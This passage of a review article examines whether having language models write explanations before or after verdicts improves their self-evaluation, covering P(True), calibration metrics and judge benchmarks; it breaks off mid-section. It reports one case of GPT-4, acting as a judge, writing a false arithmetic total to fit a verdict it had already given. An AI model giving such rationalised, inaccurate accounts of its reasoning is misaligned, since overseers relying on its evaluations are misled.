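# Do Written Explanations Improve a Language Model's Self-Evaluation? The Evidence on Self-Critique

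## What does it mean for a model to evaluate itself, and how is success measured?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. In self-evaluation, the model also judges whether its own answer is correct or good. Developers use this judgment to choose which answers to release, which to have a person check and which to generate again. In self-critique, the model also writes out what is wrong with the answer. Whether writing this critique improves the judgment depends on what the model has to do with the critique and on how the result is scored.

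Suppose a model is asked who the third president of the United States was and answers "James Monroe", when the right answer is Thomas Jefferson. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses this example in a prompt. A researcher then shows the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct. In one version of the test, the model may reply only True or False. In the other, it has to give reasons first, and might write that the first three presidents were Washington, Adams and Jefferson, that Monroe was the fifth, and that the answer is therefore False. The model here acts as a judge, True or False is its verdict, and the reasons are its explanation.

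A model can judge whether its answer is right, state the probability that it is right, or correct it. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A model can reject Monroe and then propose John Adams. It can give mostly sound verdicts and still claim 99% confidence in all of them. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so correction has to be scored separately. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives a simple way to do this for answers that a system recomputes by drawing several new solutions and taking a majority vote. Each answer scores +1 if the second attempt fixes an error, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if correctness stays the same. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy. A judge that finds every error may still not raise accuracy, because the second attempt can also be wrong.

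### Where the explanation stands

A judge can give no explanation, write one before the verdict (explanation-first) or write one after it (verdict-first). The order matters because each token depends only on the tokens before it. In the verdict-first case, the model draws a verdict *v* from P(*v* | question, answer) and then an explanation *e* from P(*e* | question, answer, *v*), so the explanation cannot change the verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, pointed out this problem in a prompt then in common use, which asked the judge for a line with two scores, followed by a comprehensive explanation. They reversed the order so that the scores could draw on the explanation.

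An explanation written after the verdict can still help a human reader, but the model has already made its decision, and the explanation sometimes fails to justify it. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports ratings that did not fit the reasons written after them. When the model wrote its analysis first, the ratings and reasons agreed.

Verdicts given with and without an explanation are hard to compare, because the request for an explanation comes before the verdict in the prompt and can shift the verdict by itself. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). In one prompt format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave a mean score of 3.13 when it wrote only a score, 3.26 when it wrote the score and then reasons, and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. This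 fits the argument that reasons affect the score more when they come first. The November 2023 version gave 6.74, 7.69 and 7.54, so the order hardly mattered, but asking for reasons raised the score by almost a point. The study did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it shows that order can change a verdict but not which verdict is better.

A newer complication comes from reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought (reasoning in words) before their final output. When such a model replies only "True", it may already have written several pages of reasoning, so the visible order of verdict and explanation is little evidence of which came first. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for confidence. A number that the model states before it starts to reason can depend only on the question, and so estimates how often the model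 would solve it, whereas a number stated at the end can also depend on the reasoning and the particular answer. Any experiment on judging "without explanation" therefore has to specify whether the model reasoned beforehand. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, for instance, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of the one model in their main panel that had it.

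### Reading off a verdict

The most informative way to read a verdict without an explanation is to look at the probabilities the model gives to the next token before it writes anything. If the model gives 0.30 to "True", 0.60 to "False" and 0.10 to other tokens, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides 0.30 by the 0.90 total for "True" and "False" to get 0.33. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell yes or no, while Yeom and colleagues use the most likely spelling of each word. All of these methods need access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

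The model can also write "True" or "False" as its verdict. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, the model in this example writes "False" every time. At temperature one, about a third of its True-or-False replies are "True", so the verdict can change between runs of the same prompt. In both cases, each reply reduces the 0.33 to one of two labels, and answers that the judge rated at 0.51 and 0.99 can get the same label.

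The same loss occurs when a judge gives a score. If it assigns a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5, the most likely score is 3 but the probability-weighted mean is 3.85. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared these two measures in 120 cases, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them.

Finally, one can ask the model to state a number, such as the probability that its guess is correct. This works through any text interface, but the scale is coarse. In the classification tasks of *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values per dataset. Using the probabilities the model assigned to each digit instead gave at least 630.

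A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on when and how it is requested. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to state their confidence along with each answer to 99 trivia questions, and again afterwards in a separate call. DeepSeek answered 91% of the questions correctly, but its later confidence averaged only 78% and was much worse calibrated than the confidence it gave with its answers. Rewording the later request changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, even though the answers were the same. The sample is small, with eight or nine errors per model, but this sensitivity suggests that a difference between prompts with and without an explanation could come from the wording of the prompts.

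Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when the judge explains first. The judge could have written many different explanations, and its overall probability of saying True is a weighted average over them: P(True) = Σ P(*e*) · P(True | *e*), summing over explanations *e*. The token probability after one explanation is P(True | *e*) for that explanation alone, which is usually closer to 0 or 1 than the average. This effect is called sharpening.

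### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Four measures recur in this literature. We can see how they differ in a small example where a model gives four answers and states its confidence that each is right.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | wrong (0) | 0.64 |
| C | 0.7 | right (1) | 0.09 |
| D | 0.4 | wrong (0) | 0.16 |

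Accuracy is the share of cases that are right, and it can be measured for the answers or for the judge's verdicts on them. The accuracy of the answers is 50%. If any confidence above 0.5 counts as a verdict of True, the judge accepts A, B and C and rejects D. Three of its four verdicts are right, so the accuracy of the verdicts is 75%. Two of the three answers it accepts are right, or 67%, which is the figure that matters to a user who sees only accepted answers. Verdict accuracy can also be high when the judge makes no attempt to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a test where the model gets nine answers in ten right, a judge that always outputs True scores 90%.

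AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half. In the example, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs (A over B, A over D and C over D) but not in the fourth (C and B), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

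AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.75. It also gives equal weight to every cut-off, although someone with time to check one answer in twenty needs the worst errors at the very bottom of the ranking. Gulati and Wunder met this problem when they compared a model's yes-or-no probabilities with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only 5% of the answers could be reviewed.

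A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The crudest check compares mean confidence with overall accuracy. In the table these are 0.70 and 0.50, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, so researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

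The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, each of the four answers gets its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, and the ECE is 0.40. With a single bin, it is 0.20. Having only four answers exaggerates the effect, but real studies also use different bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of predictions, and Yeom and colleagues used fifteen of equal width, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model that always reports its average accuracy looks well calibrated but gives no hint as to which answers are wrong. In the example, always reporting 0.5 would give a perfect ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

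The Brier score combines the two concerns. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.90, which gives a score of 0.225. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always giving a confidence of 0.5, mostly because of the confident mistake on B. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence removes the average overconfidence without changing the ranking, and improves the score to 0.185.

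The Brier score also rewards honest confidence reports. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The model's report doesn't affect the second term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of model calibration, uses the Brier score for this reason. But the term *q*(1 − *q*) makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks. A weak model that fails nearly every problem and reports a confidence near zero each time gets an excellent score just for recognising that it nearly always fails.

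All four measures require knowing which answers are right, so scoring errors can be mistaken for findings about confidence. Yeom and colleagues first used an automated judge to mark multiple-choice answers. In a sample, the judge accepted 66% of answers while human reviewers accepted 38%, so the team replaced it with a check of the chosen letter. Meyer and colleagues' string matching made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that had unexpected spellings. A model that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident if that answer is marked wrong.

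### P(True), the baseline without explanations

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, set the baseline for self-evaluation without explanations. They studied language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, and did nearly all of the work on "pure" models, which are trained only to predict text. The models are far less capable than those of 2026, but the method is still a standard point of comparison.

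The researchers started with multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the model had to answer with only a letter, the largest model's probabilities matched well with how often the options were correct. Replacing an option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, since even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it. Asking whether a single option was True or False worked much better, which suggested a way to assess free-form answers. The model first writes an answer. The researchers then put it in a new prompt that repeats the question, gives the "proposed answer", lists the options (A) True and (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A). The model gives no reasons for this assessment, although for mathematics problems the answer being assessed included written working.

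The test covered trivia, the last words of passages of fiction, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and Python functions. Models found it harder to judge their own answers than to judge options written by people. Without examples from the task, P(True) separated right from wrong answers noticeably well for the largest model, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated and often near 50%. Calibration became reasonable with twenty worked examples in the prompt, but adding examples did little for AUROC. The examples mainly adjusted the model's probabilities, much like the subtraction of 0.2 in the table above.

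Some of the results labelled zero-shot were not strictly "without examples", because they used a fixed prompt with six hand-written examples, on presidents, sums and missing words. The twenty examples were a random sample from the test in question. So part of the contrast is between general examples and examples that reveal how hard the specific task is for the model. A user with a new kind of question would have only the general examples.

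The verdicts were still useful, because answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more often right than answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking than at answering. These results may not hold for current models, which developers train further after text prediction. In a brief check, models trained with human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, though flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this.

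The researchers also drew five answers from the model and showed it all of them before asking it to judge one. For the presidential question, the list read James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model then had to say whether Monroe was right. This improved performance significantly on all the short-answer tasks and less on code and word problems, where five attempts are hard to compare at a glance. The list contains no reasons, but it shows the judge what else the model might have said and how often. Extra text before a verdict can therefore help without explaining anything, so a gain from written explanations doesn't by itself show that the reasoning in them helped. Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, either. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight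 recurred in all three additional samples.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried two ways of estimating a related quantity, P(IK), which is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question before it has proposed one. In the verbal approach, they trained the model to respond to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. In the other, they added a value head, a small extra output that produces a number directly, and trained it on the model's results from 30 attempts at each question. They had hoped that worked examples would help the verbal approach on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, and they continued with the value head. They noted that the verbal approach deserved further study, and later researchers have returned to it many times.

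The trained head did well on tasks like those it was trained on. After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions but only 0.606 on the missing-word passages, where its Brier score was a poor 0.431. Training on several kinds of task raised the AUROC on the passages to 0.853, so the model had a usable signal there that training on trivia alone had not brought out.

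P(True) has had a mixed record since. Yeom and colleagues applied it to ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in six languages. Mean AUROC on three benchmarks ran from 0.69 to 0.82, high enough to rank answers usefully, but mean calibration error ran from 0.27 to 0.37, too high for the scores to be used as probabilities. In one case, a correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instructions were in English and below 0.001 when they were in Chinese. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 across three models, barely above guessing. For Gemini, asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.81. A test of explanations against P(True) can therefore look very good or very bad because of the task alone, whatever the explanations contribute.

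### Does the model know which text is its own?

In self-evaluation, a model evaluates an answer that it wrote, but it may not have information about who wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no explicit way to distinguish their own tokens from tokens supplied by someone else. In their prompt, they called the answer a "proposed answer" and did not say who wrote it.

Later models do not reliably recognise their own writing when asked. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to write short texts and then say whether they had written each text in the pool. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would have scored 90%. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list of the ten, they did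 about as well as chance and attributed nearly everything to the GPT and Claude families. Other tests have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews some that found modest self-recognition and one that found none, in which models picked the answer they thought best.

There is better evidence that models internally distinguish their own writing from that of others. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities while it reads a text. Each of five chat models was more certain of the next token when reading its own responses than those of the other four. A version of Llama trained only on text prediction, the kind of model that Kadavath and colleagues mostly used, showed no such gap. The chat version could also often report that someone else had inserted the opening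 of its answer, apparently by comparing the text with what it had been about to write. But these reports and the drop in uncertainty appear to rely on different mechanisms, so a model that is more certain when reading its own text may not use that difference when it evaluates the text.

A model can also have trouble judging its own answers even when it doesn't recognise them as its own. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size assess answers from every other size, and answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. They suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between right and wrong, because an answer such as "James Monroe" that seemed plausible enough to write still seems plausible when the model judges it.

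## Does explaining first make a model a more accurate judge?

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A judge that may reply only True or False must therefore finish checking the answer before it writes that one token. If it writes its reasons first, it can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Explaining first should therefore help most when an answer takes several steps to check, and help little when the judgment depends only on whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

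*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a customer buys five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer gives the total as $115 and another as $295. To see that both are wrong, a judge has to multiply each price by the number of books, add the results and compare the sum with each answer. This is easy when the steps are written out (100 + 90 + 90 = 280).

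GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, nevertheless chose the $295 answer. The researchers had prompted it to explain before giving a verdict, but it began its reply by stating that this answer was correct. It then worked out the three products correctly but wrote that they added up to $295, which matches the verdict it had already given and not the actual sum. When given the same question without the two answers, GPT-4 got $280.

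### The early tests

Zheng and colleagues then counted such failures. They gave GPT-4 two much weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and recorded how often it called a wrong answer right. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases. When told to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, it failed in 6. Finally, the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the two answers, and put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference. It then failed in 3.

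All three prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict, so this was not a test of reasoning against no reasoning. The prompts differed in what the explanation had to contain. GPT-4 often missed the errors when it compared the two answers in general terms, and caught most of them when it tried to solve the problem itself. Even then, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was judging, which is probably why it did better still when it solved the problem without seeing them. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be luck, but the drop from 14 to 3 is much less likely to be.

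Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, included a judge that wrote only a score. They had ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023) rate news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chatbot replies from the Topical-Chat dataset, each on four qualities such as coherence or fluency. Such ratings have no right answer, so Chiang and Lee measured how closely ChatGPT's ratings followed human ratings. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The table averages their results over the four qualities.

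| What the prompt asked for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Score, in any form of reply | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Analysing first gave the best average on both datasets. But most of the improvement over "score only" also appeared when ChatGPT explained its score afterwards, when the explanation could not affect it. On SummEval, explaining afterwards raised the average by 0.15, compared with 0.18 for analysing first. The prompt that left the form of the reply open also did better than "score only", although ChatGPT mostly answered it with just a number too.

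Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to justify its rating tends to pick one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. The request for an explanation itself affected the ratings, as it did with one version of GPT-4 in the dialogue ratings by Chen, Chu and Nakayama. It is therefore fairer to compare explaining before the rating with explaining after it, and Chiang and Lee found no significant advantage for either order. They advised asking for an explanation in either position.

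### Switching the reasoning on and off

Some reasoning models can work with their long chain of thought on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model and the prompt stay the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small versions of Qwen 3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judges had to pick the better of two responses in RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better response is known. They saw each pair in both orders. The researchers also tried other ways to improve a judge that does not think first. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the four categories of the benchmark:

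| Judge | Accuracy | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without thinking | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Detailed rubric in the prompt | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| With thinking | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking added 10.5 percentage points, more than any other method. The table is also some evidence against the objection that thinking helps only because the model computes more. Combining several verdicts took three times the computation of a single verdict and added less than a point, while the worked examples took eight times as much and added 4.5 points.

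The control is only partial, though. In those cases, the judge uses the extra computation to read more text or repeat the same quick judgment, whereas in a chain of thought each step can build on the last. Jayarao and colleagues did not run a stricter test, in which the judge writes the same number of meaningless tokens, such as a long row of dots, before its verdict. If accuracy rose just as much in that test, the content of the reasoning would not matter.

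The gain depended heavily on the task. On reasoning tasks, which cover mathematics and code, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 96%. On ordinary chat, the model was already right 95% of the time and gained one point. On harder chat comparisons, its accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. Jayarao and colleagues say these harder comparisons show the largest gap at every model size, but in their figures the gap is slightly larger on reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter model and much larger for the 1.7-billion one.

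Safety was the exception. Here the judge decides, for example, whether a model was right to refuse a request. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 84% to 88%, but a rubric that spelled out what counts as a good refusal raised it to 95% without any thinking. A judge that doesn't know what standard to apply can't work it out by reasoning more. The judge also needs some basic ability. Even with thinking on, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety and on the harder chat comparisons, which is worse than random guessing.

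Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same division in a similar experiment with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks. Thinking improved accuracy mainly in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases thinking lowered accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases to see why. Thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or whether an answer was consistent with itself. On factual recall and short questions, the two modes usually agreed, so thinking had little to add. In some cases, the chain of thought introduced irrelevant considerations, and the judge changed a right verdict to a wrong one. Since thinking takes much more computation than a direct verdict, they recommend a system that decides case by case whether to use it. The potential benefit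 of such a system shrank as the models grew, because larger models judged better without thinking.

These two experiments tested long chains of thought in models that are small by 2026 standards, so they don't show what a few sentences of explanation would do. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes closer, comparing judges that wrote a detailed explanation before their verdict with the same judges told to give only the verdict. On hard items, the verdicts of weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without the explanation. Top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent, and sometimes became more so. One test of consistency was whether the answer with the higher score also won when the judge compared the two directly. A judge can pass this test and still be wrong every time, so the results are only indirect evidence about accuracy.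 They fit the idea that a stronger model can do more of the evaluation before it writes anything.

### Does more reasoning help strong models?

Most recent models reason to some extent by default, so the question is usually how much reasoning a judge needs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges of 600 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Each judge worked at low and medium reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies, and with three prompts of different lengths.

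Across all 60 combinations, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Changing the effort moved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 0.3 points on the 47 answers that divided the judges most. It reversed 13.5% of the verdicts on those 47 answers, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

This result is limited evidence about the effect of reasoning, because each judge saw the verified answer next to the one it had to check. The judge only had to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing, which rarely takes many steps, rather than solve a problem from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges also reasoned in both conditions, so the study compares some reasoning with more reasoning.

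The labels also came mostly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct, and they labeled only the other 47 cases by hand. On the 429 answers where all the judges agreed, every judge scored 100% by definition, at either level of effort. If nearly all of them made the same error, it would be counted as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their findings on accuracy.

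The prompts had a clearer effect, though on the type of error rather than on accuracy. The longest prompt, which included a step-by-step reasoning procedure, detailed instructions and more examples, changed overall accuracy very little. But accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and only 52% with the longest. The judges had become stricter, rejecting more right answers as well as more wrong ones. That could be an improvement for someone who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out, but comparing accuracy alone would not show it. Because the long prompt changed several things at once, the reasoning procedure may not have been the cause.

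### Ratings with little to work out

Many judging tasks involve no calculation. In *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had models score short comments students wrote after a lecture, describing what they had found interesting or confusing. The scale ran from 1 for a vague comment to 4 for one with specific details about the course. Length is a poor guide to the score. "Writing the problem statement" earned a 4, while two sentences about being bored on a Friday earned a 1.

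The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Mistral-8B, the best of their three models, reached 0.595 when it gave only a score and 0.556 when they told it to write a brief explanation first. They repeated the comparison with different sets of worked examples in the prompt, for eight settings in all. Explaining first raised agreement in three settings, made no difference in one and lowered it in four.

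The best result of any judge, 0.624, came from one that gave no explanation but saw three similar comments with their human scores. A small classifier that the researchers had trained on several thousand scored comments did better, at 0.658. Both had information about how people apply the scale, which an explanation doesn't provide. Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that explaining first can lower a judge's accuracy on other tasks too.

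If the difficulty lies in the standard rather than the individual text, it may make more sense to have the model explain the standard. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from educational psychology, where students who explain new material to themselves tend to learn it better. Before rating any text, the model explains what the task instructions mean, what is new in them and how they relate to what it already knows. The researchers then add this explanation to the prompt for every text.

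They compared this with Chiang and Lee's method, in which the model analyses each text before scoring it, and with G-Eval, an older method. G-Eval also adds to the prompt a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote in advance, then asks only for a score. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings on Topical-Chat when each judge rated each text once.

| Judge | G-Eval | Analysis of each text | Explanation of the task |
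| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.653 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.690 |
| Command R+ | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.700 |

Explaining the task gave the highest average with all four models. Analysing each text was less reliable, and with two models it did worse than G-Eval. So the benefit Chiang and Lee found with ChatGPT in 2023 did not appear with every later model.

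The advantage of explaining the task is often slight, however. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 0.007 higher than G-Eval. When Claude 3 Sonnet rated each text 20 times and the researchers averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of any one faulty analysis, analysing each text did as well as explaining the task (0.668 against 0.663).

It is also unclear why only some kinds of preparatory text would help. Chiang and Lee tested G-Eval's evaluation steps separately and found no consistent benefit, noting that the steps often only paraphrased the instructions. Wu and colleagues believe their version works because the model breaks a vague criterion into more concrete ones, but they did not compare it with other text of the same length.

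A result with a current model suggests that asking concrete questions first helps. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. In one version, a single prompt had the model judge, in order, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts named in the explanation, and how good the explanation was overall. Measured against an exact check, the overall rating had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 when the model gave only that rating. The earlier answers were just numbers from 1 to 5, with no reasons, but judging whether the changes would work seems to have made the overall rating more informative.

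### Judging research proposals

Open-ended judgments are harder to test because people disagree about the right verdict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, and they use this figure as the human score. Scores on the benchmark measure agreement with experts, since nobody knows which projects would have turned out better.

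At maximum reasoning effort, the models scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. In a separate test of five models at different effort levels, it was the only one that clearly benefited from more reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time.

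With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so these results could be due to chance. The gain appeared in both formats, but both used the same proposals and the same human choices. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November. Two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of such proposals.

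Some of the errors came from reasoning about the wrong criterion. Claude had written each proposal in response to a question, and both the researchers and the models were told not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered it. Still, when both proposals responded to the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications suggested that fit with the question had decided the judgment. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. More reasoning about the wrong criterion would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues saw judges drift into irrelevant considerations in much the same way.

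*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested 14 models, most of them recent and many at high reasoning effort, on choices between two ways to continue a project. On two sets of research choices, they averaged 50.9% and 50.8% accuracy. Extensive reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment here, but without a comparison at low effort, we can't tell whether it made any difference.

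Results on the same benchmark suggest that the contrast between checkable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain everything. On engineering choices, the models averaged 58.1% in one set and 35.9% in another that the researchers had constructed differently. An engineering choice is not necessarily easier to judge than a research choice. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the judge can carry out a check that would settle the question. It can recompute a sum or trace code in its chain of thought, but it can't run a research project there.

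### Judging one's own answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers that the judging model had not written. GPT-4 checked the mathematics of two weaker models, ChatGPT rated other systems' summaries and chat replies, and Mistral scored students' answers. None of the ten judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study had written the answers either. Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to judging its own work, because the model that wrote the answers was from the same company. At least 96.6% of its errors were cases where it accepted a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did take the TASTE test on its own proposals, but its score was indistinguishable from guessing.

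*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* includes a small check of how well models judge their own explanations. Its three judges rated explanations from 20 models, including themselves, and leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. That rules out a drastic failure on their own explanations, but these were only about a twentieth of the total, so a moderate difference would hardly have shown.

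In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4, on their own output. They asked each model to produce something with a known property and then, in a separate run, to identify that property. For example, a model had to write a paragraph of exactly 56 words and then count the words in it. The models did badly, and prompting them to reason step by step usually did not help.

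But the scoring makes this hard to interpret. If the model was asked for 56 words, wrote 63, and later counted 63, Tan and colleagues marked the correct count as a failure because it did not match the request. A chain of thought that made the counting more accurate could therefore leave the score unchanged or lower it.

These gains may not carry over to a model judging its own answers. In the bookstore example, GPT-4 could solve the problem, so a fresh solution would have exposed the error in someone else's answer. When a model judges its own wrong answer, it has already failed at the problem at least once, and a new attempt may fail in the same way. This would add to the difficulty that Kadavath and colleagues' models already had judging their own answers without explanations.

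The effect of explaining first also depends on how the model produced the answer. If it answered immediately and reasons only when it judges, the explanation adds reasoning that the answer lacked. A reasoning model has usually done that reasoning before it answers, so its explanation can add something only if it takes a different approach or catches a mistake in the original reasoning.

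## Why does the verdict change with the explanation, and what does that do to confidence?

A judge that explains first can write a different explanation each time it assesses the same answer. Unless the temperature is zero, an early word can differ between runs and change the text that follows. For example, a model judging the answer "James Monroe was the third president" might list the first three presidents in one run and reject the answer. In the next run, it might write only that Monroe was an early president and accept it.

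If *x* is the question with the proposed answer, *e* an explanation and *v* a verdict, the judge's overall probability of giving that verdict is

P(*v* | *x*) = Σ P(*e* | *x*) · P(*v* | *x*, *e*)

This is the same weighted average as for P(True) earlier. In practice the judge writes only one explanation, so a single random draw replaces the average.

### What one draw costs

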